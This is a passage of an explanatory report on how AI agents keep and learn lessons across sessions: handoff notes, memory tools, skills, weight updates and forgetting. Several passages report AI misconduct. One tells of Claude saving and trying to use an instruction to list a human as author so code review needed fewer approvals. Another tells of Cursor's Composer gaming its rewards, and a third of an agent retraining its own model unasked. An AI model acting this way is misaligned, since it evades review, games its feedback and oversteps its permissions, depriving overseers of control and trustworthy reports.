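The feature list makes it harder for a session to stop early, because it shows what still fails. But it records only what the software must do, not why the code is written the way it is. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes the same gap in research projects, where a new session can see what the files contain but not why an earlier one organised them that way. It proposes a log of decisions and reasons, with a few lines per session. In the shop, one line about the old provider's lost requests could stop a later session from deleting the second refund run.

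Some parts of these harnesses compensate for a model's habits rather than its lack of memory. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared what it believed was its context limit, even with compaction. Starting a fresh session with a written handoff solved the problem. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit, so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. Evidence that an older model needed a certain kind of handoff may therefore not apply to a newer one.

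Another approach avoids permanent deletion. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores a complete log of each session outside the context window. The agent can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular decision, but it has to realise that there is something to search for. In Woolford and Suzuki's main experiment, agents with the full search tool made 37 searches, but only eight concerned the design or earlier decisions. Six of those returned the original plan, and five of the six runs went on to follow it.

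### What a new session gains from notes

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work a handoff saves. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks, mostly after its first edit or first test result. A second agent then took over the same files, with or without information about what the first had done. The table gives the success rate and the median number of agent events (actions and their results).

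| What the second agent received | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---:|---:|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Files and full record | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Files and free-form summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Either kind of note achieved more than three-quarters of the full record's reduction in events for Qwen, but only about half for Devstral. The effect on success was less certain, and with notes it was statistically significant only for Devstral. An agent without notes can often work out what happened, but doing so takes time.

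Files alone were least adequate when the first agent had seen a test fail and had started changing the code in response. The second agent could see the changes but not what had failed or why the first agent had made them. Patel's summary lost the same kind of information.

These tasks would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours, so the full record was short enough to hand over. The record of a month-long project might be too long, and the realistic options would then be notes or a searchable log. Structured notes did no better overall than free-form ones, which suggests that layout matters less than whether the notes contain the right information.

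### Projects that ran for days or weeks

Anthropic has published several examples of long projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives the most detail about sessions and cost. The music program comes from Anthropic's work on harness design, and the last two projects come from its June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Project | Duration | Sessions and cost | Outcome |
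|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, Opus 4.6 | Two weeks, 16 agents | Nearly 2,000 sessions, just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines of code that can compile Linux |
| Music production program, Opus 4.6 | About 4 hours | $124 | Core parts work, but far from professional quality |
| Genomics study, Mythos 5 | Over a week | Not reported | A model that beat a recently published one 100 times its size |
| Changes across a 50-million-line codebase, Fable 5 | One day | Not reported | Work that Stripe said would take a team over two months |

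Anthropic sells these models and chose which projects to publicise, so the table shows what is possible but gives little evidence of how often such projects succeed.

The compiler project is the best test of handoffs because every session started in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones. Agents read progress files to learn the project's status, and claimed a task by writing a small file so that no other agent would take it. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches.

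The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build Linux for three kinds of processor, although it needed GCC, an existing compiler, for one part of the startup code. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the compiler produced slow programs, and new features and fixes frequently broke parts that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. The breakages could also have happened because later sessions no longer knew why earlier ones had written the code as they did, and the project had no comparison that would separate this cause from the model's limits.

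The C compiler project also had unusually good feedback, because large test suites for C compilers already existed and the agents could compare their results with GCC's. An agent trying to find out why a shop's payment system runs its refund job twice would have no existing test that shows the cause.

Carlini also did some of the learning himself. The agents wrote the code without active supervision, but he noticed what kept going wrong and changed how they worked. When they kept breaking old features, he added automatic checks on every change. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he built a new test that let them work on different files.

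## Memory tools and written lessons

An agent with a memory tool can save a lesson from one task and read it before a later one, doing for itself part of what Carlini did for his compiler agents.

### From a mistake to a lesson

Suppose the shop agent deletes the second refund run because it looks like a duplicate, and a customer never gets her money back. To avoid repeating the mistake, the agent has to do six things:

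1. **Choose what to record.** The lesson could be about this job, this payment provider or duplicate jobs in general.
2. **Write it.** "Don't delete the second refund run" is less useful than a note that includes the reason and the date.
3. **Organise it.** The note should sit with related ones and not contradict them.
4. **Retrieve it.** The agent needs the note when it next edits the refund code, perhaps weeks later.
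5. **Apply it.** The agent has to recognise that the note covers the change it is about to make.
6. **Correct or delete it.** The old provider sometimes lost requests. Once the shop has moved to a new one, the second run may pay customers twice.

Memory systems differ mainly in how much of this they leave to the model.

### Extracted facts

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates most of the cycle. After each exchange between a user and an assistant, a language model reads the exchange, the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation, then lists the facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the system finds the ten most similar facts in its store. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing.

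To find similar facts, the system turns each text into a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is:

similarity = (q·m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the vector for the current question and m is the vector for a stored fact. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The facts with the highest scores go into the context window.

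Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LOCOMO, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and another language model graded the answers.

| What the model received | Score | Time within which 95% of answers arrived |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full conversation | 72.9% | 17.1 seconds |
| Mem0's facts | 66.9% | 1.4 seconds |
| Mem0's facts, linked in a graph | 68.4% | 2.6 seconds |
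| Best method of retrieving raw passages | 61.0% | 1.9 seconds |
| Memories saved by ChatGPT | 52.9% | 0.9 seconds |

The company behind Mem0 ran this test, and even so its system was less accurate than using the full conversation, though it saved time and tokens. The conversations averaged only 26,000 tokens, which fit easily in a current context window, so the design makes more sense for histories that are too long to include. LOCOMO tests how well a model recalls what people said and doesn't measure whether an agent does its next job better.

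ChatGPT's result shows how a poor choice about what to save limits every later step in the cycle. Most of its saved memories had no dates, although the prompt had asked for them, and it scored 21.7% on questions about when things happened, compared with 55.5% for Mem0.

Retrieval by similarity can miss the most useful note if it doesn't resemble the task. If someone asks the shop agent to tidy up duplicate jobs, a search may not find "The old provider sometimes loses requests", because the two texts have little in common. Automatic deletion is also risky, since a correct fact is lost if the model wrongly detects a contradiction. The graph version of Mem0 marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them, so it can still answer questions about the past.

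### An edited playbook

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, stores strategies instead of separate facts. The agent keeps a playbook in its context window, and language models improve it in three roles. A generator attempts the task, a reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns those lessons into short new entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook and removes duplicates.

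The language model never rewrites the whole playbook, because doing so can erase most of its contents. In one case, a model that rewrote its notes after each task had accumulated about 18,000 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes. This resembles a bad compaction, except that the damage carries over to every later task.

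ACE's developers tested it on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Venmo. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, updating the playbook from task to task raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.5%. The agent never saw the correct answers, but it could see whether its code ran.

Results were less consistent when the feedback was poor. On a test of labelling figures in financial reports, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the reflector had the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. Accuracy on a second finance test improved in both cases. The fall may have occurred because the reflector drew lessons from wrong answers it had misjudged as correct, and the playbook then carried those lessons into later questions.

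Even accurate feedback can lead an agent to a false generalisation. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that forecast furniture sales and learned its score after each round. It decided that it had predicted too many sales of king-size beds in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score dropped slightly, it decided that it had predicted too few and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. The agent treated each round's result as a rule about long-run demand.

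Asawa and colleagues also independently tested both designs. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 improved with experience about as much as an agent that kept its full history, while ACE improved less than half as much and cost over three times more.

### Files and skills that agents write

The simplest design gives the agent a folder and lets it decide what to put there. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes one such service, in which several agents can share what they learn. Developers can export and manage the files, so they can find and delete a bad lesson, which would be much harder if the lesson were in a model's weights.

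A file can also hold a *skill*, a reusable procedure with a description of when to use it. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses skills to play Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player assembles a deck of cards and fights a series of enemies. The agent starts each decision with a fresh prompt containing the current game state, the relevant rules and any skills whose conditions are met.

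After a game, the system can also propose new skills by looking for fights that went worse than usual for that enemy. It tests each proposed skill three times, and the skill must help in at least two tests and do no harm in any. The system also compares the skill with existing ones and has a language model judge it. These checks reject most proposals or merge them into existing skills, so the library doesn't fill up with lessons drawn from chance events in single games.

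Cheng and colleagues first measured the effect of fixed notes by having Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten games at the lowest difficulty with each version of the agent.

| Version | Wins |
|---|---:|
| Basic prompt, no notes | 3 of 10 |
| Fuller prompt, no notes | 4 of 10 |
| Skills written by people | 6 of 10 |
| Skills made by filling in templates | 6 of 10 |
| Skills written by people, plus summaries of earlier games | 6 of 10 |

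A gap as large as 3 wins against 6 would arise by chance more than a third of the time, so the table is only weak evidence that skills help. It also provides little evidence about agents' ability to learn, because people wrote the skills or designed the templates.

A second experiment comes closer to on-the-job learning. The agent moved up a difficulty level after each win and retried the level after each loss. Versions that could update their notes between games went on to attempt levels 6 to 8, while the others stopped at levels 2 to 4. This is encouraging, but a version that plays more games also has more chances to move up.

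### Good notes that don't help

An agent can still fail in several ways after it has written the right note. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a case in which Claude didn't retrieve a note in time. A user asked Claude to improve a website, and Claude built its own tool for taking screenshots. Claude noticed that the tool might take over the user's browser during a video meeting, but used it anyway. It found only later a note in its memory that the user preferred a different tool, with instructions that had already worked on that machine. The preferred tool then captured all 34 screens in one run.

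An agent can also fail to recognize that one of its notes applies. In another of Asawa and colleagues' tests, an agent used a series of medical studies to estimate survival rates for 36 groups of patients. By the fifteenth study, its notepad contained relevant evidence from earlier ones, but the new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups. The agent decided that those groups belonged to a different study, gave them all the same estimate, and scored almost nothing for that round.

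Anthropic uses the label "correction fails" for cases in which Claude repeats a mistake even though its memory or the user's feedback contains the correction. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, the software developer Meiklejohn (2026) reports the same problem. Claude saved a lesson after each failure and then failed again, and one bug happened five times. Neither source shows how common this is, because Meiklejohn describes one person's project and Anthropic picked its examples from 886 uses of the model partly for their severity.

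Outdated notes are hard to catch when they still seem to work. Halfway through a database test, Asawa and colleagues put updated electronics prices in a new column and left the old column in place. An agent that followed its earlier notes would get an outdated price and no error message. The researchers found that agents often kept their mistaken early beliefs even after being told their answers were wrong.

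Some of the worst notes are bad rules that the agent wrote on purpose. At Anthropic, code written by an agent needed two approvals. Claude had saved an instruction to list a human as the author of its code, which would reduce the requirement to one. In a later session, Claude read the instruction and tried to follow it, but a permission check blocked the attempt. Memory tools keep shortcuts like this along with useful lessons, so someone has to review what agents store, especially if many agents share the same files.

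### Whether stronger models gain more from notes

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that file-based memory improved the model's performance at Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic didn't publish the number of games or the scores, so the improvements could have been 3 points and 1 point, or 30 and 10.

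The benefit of written lessons may grow quickly with a model's ability, because a lesson helps only if the model writes a useful one, retrieves it and applies it correctly. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each step right, 22% of its lessons will help (0.6³). If a better model gets each step right 87% of the time, 66% will help, three times as many. But a stronger model may have less to gain from notes because it can work out more without them.

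Fable 5 may have gained more because it wrote better notes or because it used them better. Giving each model the other's notes would separate these explanations. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they developed skills and game summaries with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then gave them to two other models. A win scores 100, and any other result is scored by how far the agent got.

| Model | Score without notes | Score with notes |
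|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 14.6 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 | 82.1 |

Qwen, the weakest player, and Gemini, the strongest, each gained about 12 points, while DeepSeek lost 7.5. Qwen and DeepSeek played only five games with each version and won none, so their differences could easily be noise. Still, the results don't suggest that better players benefit more from the same notes. If Fable 5's advantage is real, it may come more from writing notes than from reading them.

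Asawa and colleagues tested models that wrote their own notes in a notepad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 18.2% of the improvement available to it, compared with 9.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.8% for GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.4 had a higher total score with a notepad than Sonnet. This suggests that some models use notes much better than others, and that the difference is not just a matter of general ability. Both independent tests used models released before Fable 5, so the newest models may perform differently.

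### What written lessons can carry

Notes work well for facts, procedures and preferences that someone has stated. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and later asks for dinner ideas. A one-sentence note is enough to stop the assistant from suggesting chicken. A tested command for taking screenshots is just as easy to save.

The evidence is mixed on whether notes help when the agent has to infer patterns. Asawa and colleagues had agents play poker against opponents with fixed habits, such as one who called every bet. Sonnet 4.6 won about a third as much with its notepad as without one, so its notes about these opponents probably misled it. Yet with the same notepad it forecast furniture sales better than any other system, a task that also required finding hidden patterns.

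One difference is that the sales task let agents keep programs and trained forecasting models between rounds. An agent doesn't have to describe a pattern in words if it can save a program that has learned it. In Patel's macrophage example, an agent could save the slides the biologist had labelled, train a small image classifier on them, and run it on each new slide. The laboratory's tacit knowledge would be stored in the classifier, and the language model's weights would stay the same. This works only if the biologist labels enough slides and the task is narrow enough for a small program to learn. Training a program to match an editor's sense of which stories will interest an audience would be much harder.

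## Updating a model's weights after deployment

The language model's weights might have to change for an agent to learn an editor's sense of what will interest an audience. Training normally uses huge amounts of prepared data, but one agent's week of work provides little data, none of it prepared.

### From a week of work to an update

Suppose the shop agent has spent a week on the payment system, and its developers want to put what it learned into the weights. Its log contains a few lessons worth keeping among failed commands, dead ends and hundreds of file listings. A person or the agent has to pick out those lessons. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that current methods still depend on people feeding the model neatly packaged data.

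The developers also need a training signal. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce good answers, such as the corrected refund code. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, such as whether the tests passed, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The simplest option is to train the model to predict the next token of the raw log. In each case, gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how bad the outputs are. The size of each step depends on the *learning rate* η.

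The remaining choices are which weights to change, how often, and for which customers. Changing all the weights gives the model the most room to learn but puts all its earlier abilities at risk. Frequent updates keep the model current, but each one uses less data. A lesson about one shop's refund job is useless to other customers and possibly confidential, so it belongs in a version that only that shop uses.

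### Catastrophic forgetting

A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil another. Two weights are enough to show this. Take a network whose output is w·x, with w = (1, 0). It correctly gives 1 for an old input a = (1, 0). A new input b = (0.6, 0.8) should give 0, but gives 0.6. One training step on b, with η = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, changes the weights to (0.64, −0.48). The output for b is now 0, as it should be, but the output for a has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The general rule for this network is:

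change in the old answer = −η × (error on b) × (a·b)

The last term measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they did not overlap, a·b would be 0 and the old answer would stay the same.

Limited capacity can't fully explain forgetting, which *Nested Learning* (2025) describes as a natural result of a network having to make room for new information. Even this tiny network has room for both answers, since the weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for a and 0 for b. Training didn't reach those weights because it used only b.

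*Replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data, would find those weights. It works well in practice, but *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has to rehearse more material as it gains experience. Current models also go through several kinds of training, and replay would have to preserve the results of each.

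A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it reduces learning too. With η = 0.5, the old answer falls only to 0.82, but the new one moves only halfway to its target, from 0.6 to 0.3. A useful method has to improve on this trade-off.

### Small added sets of weights

The most popular way to adapt a large model cheaply is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

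W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two added matrices contain 131,072 weights in total, less than 1% as many as W. Transformer compares the memory needed for one of these *adapters* to that of a short iPhone video. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

Because W is frozen, developers can remove the adapter and get the original model back. The model can still forget while the adapter is in use, because BA affects its response to old inputs as well as new ones. LoRA usually causes less forgetting than changing all the weights, but the model also learns less. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for altering a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

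### Sparse memory finetuning

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap between old and new knowledge. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only a few of these slots, so adding a new fact should usually leave most old ones unchanged.

Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, however, and training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot i with a formula from document search:

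score(i) = (share of this batch's lookups that use i) × log((|B| + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

A batch is the set of texts in one training step. B is a sample of 1,000 batches of ordinary training text, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. The logarithm is about 4.6 if only nine batches use the slot, and 0 if all 1,000 do, in which case the slot never changes. Training updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time in the main test.

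In that test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting with a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The score on those questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts just as well.

This is a large improvement, but the model was small and the lessons were isolated facts. The model also had a memory table from the start, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) partly removes this last limitation by adding memory layers to models after their main training, and it reports fast learning with little forgetting. Neither paper tests whether the method can teach a skill such as tracing a fault in unfamiliar code.

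### Models that write their own training data

Training on raw text can achieve surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on a short passage, then asked it questions without showing it the text. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to only 33.5%. Their method, SEAL, teaches the model to turn the passage into better training material:

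1. The model reads the passage and writes a *self-edit*, typically a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit, using LoRA.
3. The copy answers questions without seeing the passage.
4. The original model trains to write more self-edits like the ones that led to the best answers.

| Training material | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
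|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's untrained self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could fully understand when they were in its context window, so keeping the text there would have worked far better than SEAL did. The model also retained less of the earlier passages as it made more self-edits.

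Step 3 requires questions with known answers, which a week of work doesn't supply. It is also slow, because testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, would take four to six hours if the 500 tests ran one at a time. A provider could do this step once, before release, and the model would then only need to write a self-edit and train on it.

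In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model examined its graded answers to maths problems and found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens. After weakening that pattern, it answered about 32 more of 490 new problems correctly, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) writes that people may come to see the work as a turning point. But the edit corrected a bad habit and didn't add new knowledge, which the shop agent needs.

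### Self-distillation

A model often does better with a worked example in its context window. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train it to do as well without the example. They use two versions of one model. The teacher sees the task x and an expert's example c, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer y, and training reduces this loss:

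L(θ) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π(y|x, c)]

The two terms are the log-probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the answer, and E is the average over the student's answers. The loss is zero when the student, without the example, behaves exactly as the teacher does with it. In practice, a variant that swaps the two distributions worked best. Because the student trains on its own answers rather than an expert's, its behaviour has to change less, and it forgets less.

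To test how well a model learns new knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after the model's training ended. Their indirect questions were about things the articles imply, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
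| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Unchanged weights, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as putting the right article in the context window, and much better than SEAL. In another test, a model trained with self-distillation learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, and kept each skill as it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, the model began losing each skill as soon as it moved on to the next. Self-distillation still slightly weakened some of the model's earlier abilities, and it needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning.

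Larger models gained more from self-distillation. On the science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better in one with 7 billion and 7 points better in one with 14 billion. If this trend continues, today's much larger models could benefit considerably.

The teacher is only as good as the model's in-context learning, so self-distillation mainly makes that learning last. This could still matter for Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra, because after a model had absorbed the chapter on matrices, the teacher would start the next chapter with that knowledge already in its weights. Nobody has tested whether understanding builds up this way over a whole textbook.

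An agent's log rarely contains expert examples, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher feedback, such as error messages, instead of correct answers. This method suits agents better because failed commands usually produce error messages.

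### Training on text while reading it

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that updates its weights as it reads. The model predicts each token in a stretch of about 1,000, compares its predictions with the real text, and takes one training step before continuing. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore leads to about 128 updates. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model retains information from earlier text only in its weights.

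An ordinary model learns poorly this way because its training rewarded good predictions from fixed weights. Tandon and colleagues instead choose starting weights that give the lowest average loss when these updates take place during reading:

minimise (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and Wₜ₋₁ are the weights after updating on the text before that token. This version updates the weights after every token, while the real system updates them after each group of tokens. To limit forgetting, the system updates only the last quarter of the network's blocks, and each of those also contains a fixed layer that protects earlier knowledge.

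A model with 3 billion weights that updated them as it read predicted the text of books slightly better than one with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But it found a pass key hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. An agent built this way might learn a codebase's general style but forget the name of the test server, so it would still need files for exact facts. The updates also lasted for only one text in these tests, and keeping them longer would raise the usual problem of forgetting.

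### Google's nested learning and sleep

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposes updating different parts of a network at different rates. One block might change every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, so fast blocks follow recent events while slow ones preserve older knowledge. Their test model, Hope, handled long texts better than several other designs. Liu told the publication *Transformer* that the idea wasn't new and probably just made the model forget a little less. Behrouz himself doubted it was enough to solve continual learning.

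The sleep framework adds periods in which the model takes in no new data. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe two stages. In *consolidation*, the model moves what a fast block has learned into a slower one before the fast block changes:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and freezes the rest.
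3. It trains the new weights so that the model will behave after the update as it did before.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights for reuse.

In the *dreaming* stage, the model writes practice material and learns which kinds improve its performance, as in SEAL. On SEAL's single-passage test, the best version scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL. Without dreaming, it scored 35.7%, only a few points above the untrained model, so most of the gain on this test came from dreaming, the idea already in SEAL.

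Consolidation helped more in a translation test with two languages the models had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang. A standard model that relied on its context window did much worse when it learned both in sequence than when it learned each alone. The version with three consolidation stages did almost as well in sequence as it did with each language alone. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026. The published tests mostly use models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Each period of sleep also activates more weights, and nobody has shown how this would work over months of use.

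### What Cursor's models learn from users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already retrains released models on how people use them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how this works for the code-completion model that Patel cites. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

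0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor releases a new version and collects the data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion.

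*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the agent, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison with the previous model, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor based Composer 2.5 on an open model, Kimi K2.5, so a company doesn't need to build its own model from scratch to do this.

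Composer, like Tab, learns about programmers in general. It might learn that people dislike needless edits, but it is unlikely to learn why one company's refund job runs twice. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations, and they expect feedback to become rarer as tasks get longer. Users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, whereas an agent on a four-week project might get only a few dozen reviews.

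### How many examples an update needs

A person who is told once that a client hates exclamation marks will probably remember. Lin and colleagues use learning a preference from a single message as an example of why updating weights is hard, because training repeatedly on so little text can damage the model's general abilities. In their test, they rephrased each fact many times to fill a batch of 64.

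Composer requires far more text. At the earlier estimate of 100,000 tokens a day, a billion tokens is 10,000 working days of text, or about 40 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Composer's training aims for small improvements across many kinds of code and relies on reactions that are often ambiguous. Shenfeld and colleagues' test is closer to reading documentation. A person could read the disaster articles in about two working days, and the questions and answers written from them were roughly five times as long.

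Models can therefore learn facts from a modest amount of material if it is rewritten many times. Rewriting helps much less with preferences. If an editor comments on 20 drafts, a thousand paraphrases of those comments still contain evidence about only 20 drafts. A person would have the same limited evidence but seems to generalise better from it. None of these experiments tests how well models generalise from a few examples of one person's taste.

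### A separate version for each customer

A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so full copies for 1,000 customers would need 140 terabytes. Adapters 1% as large would need 1.4 terabytes, and all the customers could share one copy of the base model. Storage is therefore manageable if a small adapter can hold enough of what the agent learns. Upgrades are more awkward because an adapter fits only one set of base weights. Each new model would need new adapters, whereas a file of notes works with any model that can read it.

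Sharing one updated model among all customers avoids these costs, but a model can sometimes reproduce its training data, so one shop's secrets could appear in a competitor's session. If the company restores last week's version to remove a bad lesson, it also loses everything else the model has learned since then.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that companies will adopt better memory and revised instructions first, because people can inspect and reverse them. It calls routine weight updating a trust problem and says companies also have to guard against users who deliberately supply bad data.

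A small customer may be unable to tell whether an update helped. Suppose users normally keep half of an agent's edits, and an update raises this to 51%. A standard comparison needs about 39,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor has enough users for that, but one team doesn't. A small team could notice a large improvement or a serious failure, but it couldn't verify smaller changes.

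### Safety tests on a model that changes

At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", as Transformer reports. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a company could release more than 30 versions during a week-long evaluation. Cursor tests each version before release, but automated tests that fit into five hours can't replace weeks of expert examination.

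The danger is greater because training on users' reactions can teach a model to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls when it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards, but neither would have shown up in an evaluation done before this training.

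An agent with access to its own weights could start an update itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments in which an agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced its own model without being asked. The researchers also found that such training could remove learned refusals.

Frozen weights don't guarantee safe behaviour either, because notes can change what an agent does, as Claude's saved instruction for getting around code review showed. But reviewers can read notes directly, which they can't yet do with weight updates. Developers could make updates easier to control by freezing the evaluated model and putting all new learning in an adapter. Switching off the adapter would restore the model that passed the tests, but it would also remove everything the agent had learned about the project, so a customer in the third week of a four-week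 job would be reluctant to do it.

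## Repeated mistakes and ignored feedback in long runs

An agent can have everything it needs in its context window and still not change what it does. Suppose the shop agent runs a database command, gets an error message that the table has a new name, and runs the same command again. Better notes wouldn't help, because the information is already in its context. If this happens often, no store of text can fully replace on-the-job learning.

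### Four ways to fail to update

The simplest failure is to repeat an action that has just failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times in a row, and another that kept saying it was giving up. One proposed cause is that a failed action often changes nothing the agent can see. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model tried to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. When a joint didn't move, the puzzle looked the same, so nothing prompted the model to try something else. Success was lower where such loops were more common (a correlation of −0.69), though failing also gives a model more time to repeat itself.

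An agent can also hold on to an early false belief, like the one that trusted a false claim in its own summary that nobody could intercept a program's copy function. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) attributes such failures to later steps reusing earlier results as if they were correct. When something goes wrong, agents tend to patch the immediate problem without rechecking the assumption behind it.

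In a third kind of failure, the agent accepts a correction and later reverses it. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) interprets the bed-sales forecasting example this way, since the agent's second revision returned to its original mistake. If the agent had remembered both scores, it would have had reason to try a forecast in between. The score also combined several things, so it didn't necessarily show whether the forecast was too high or too low.

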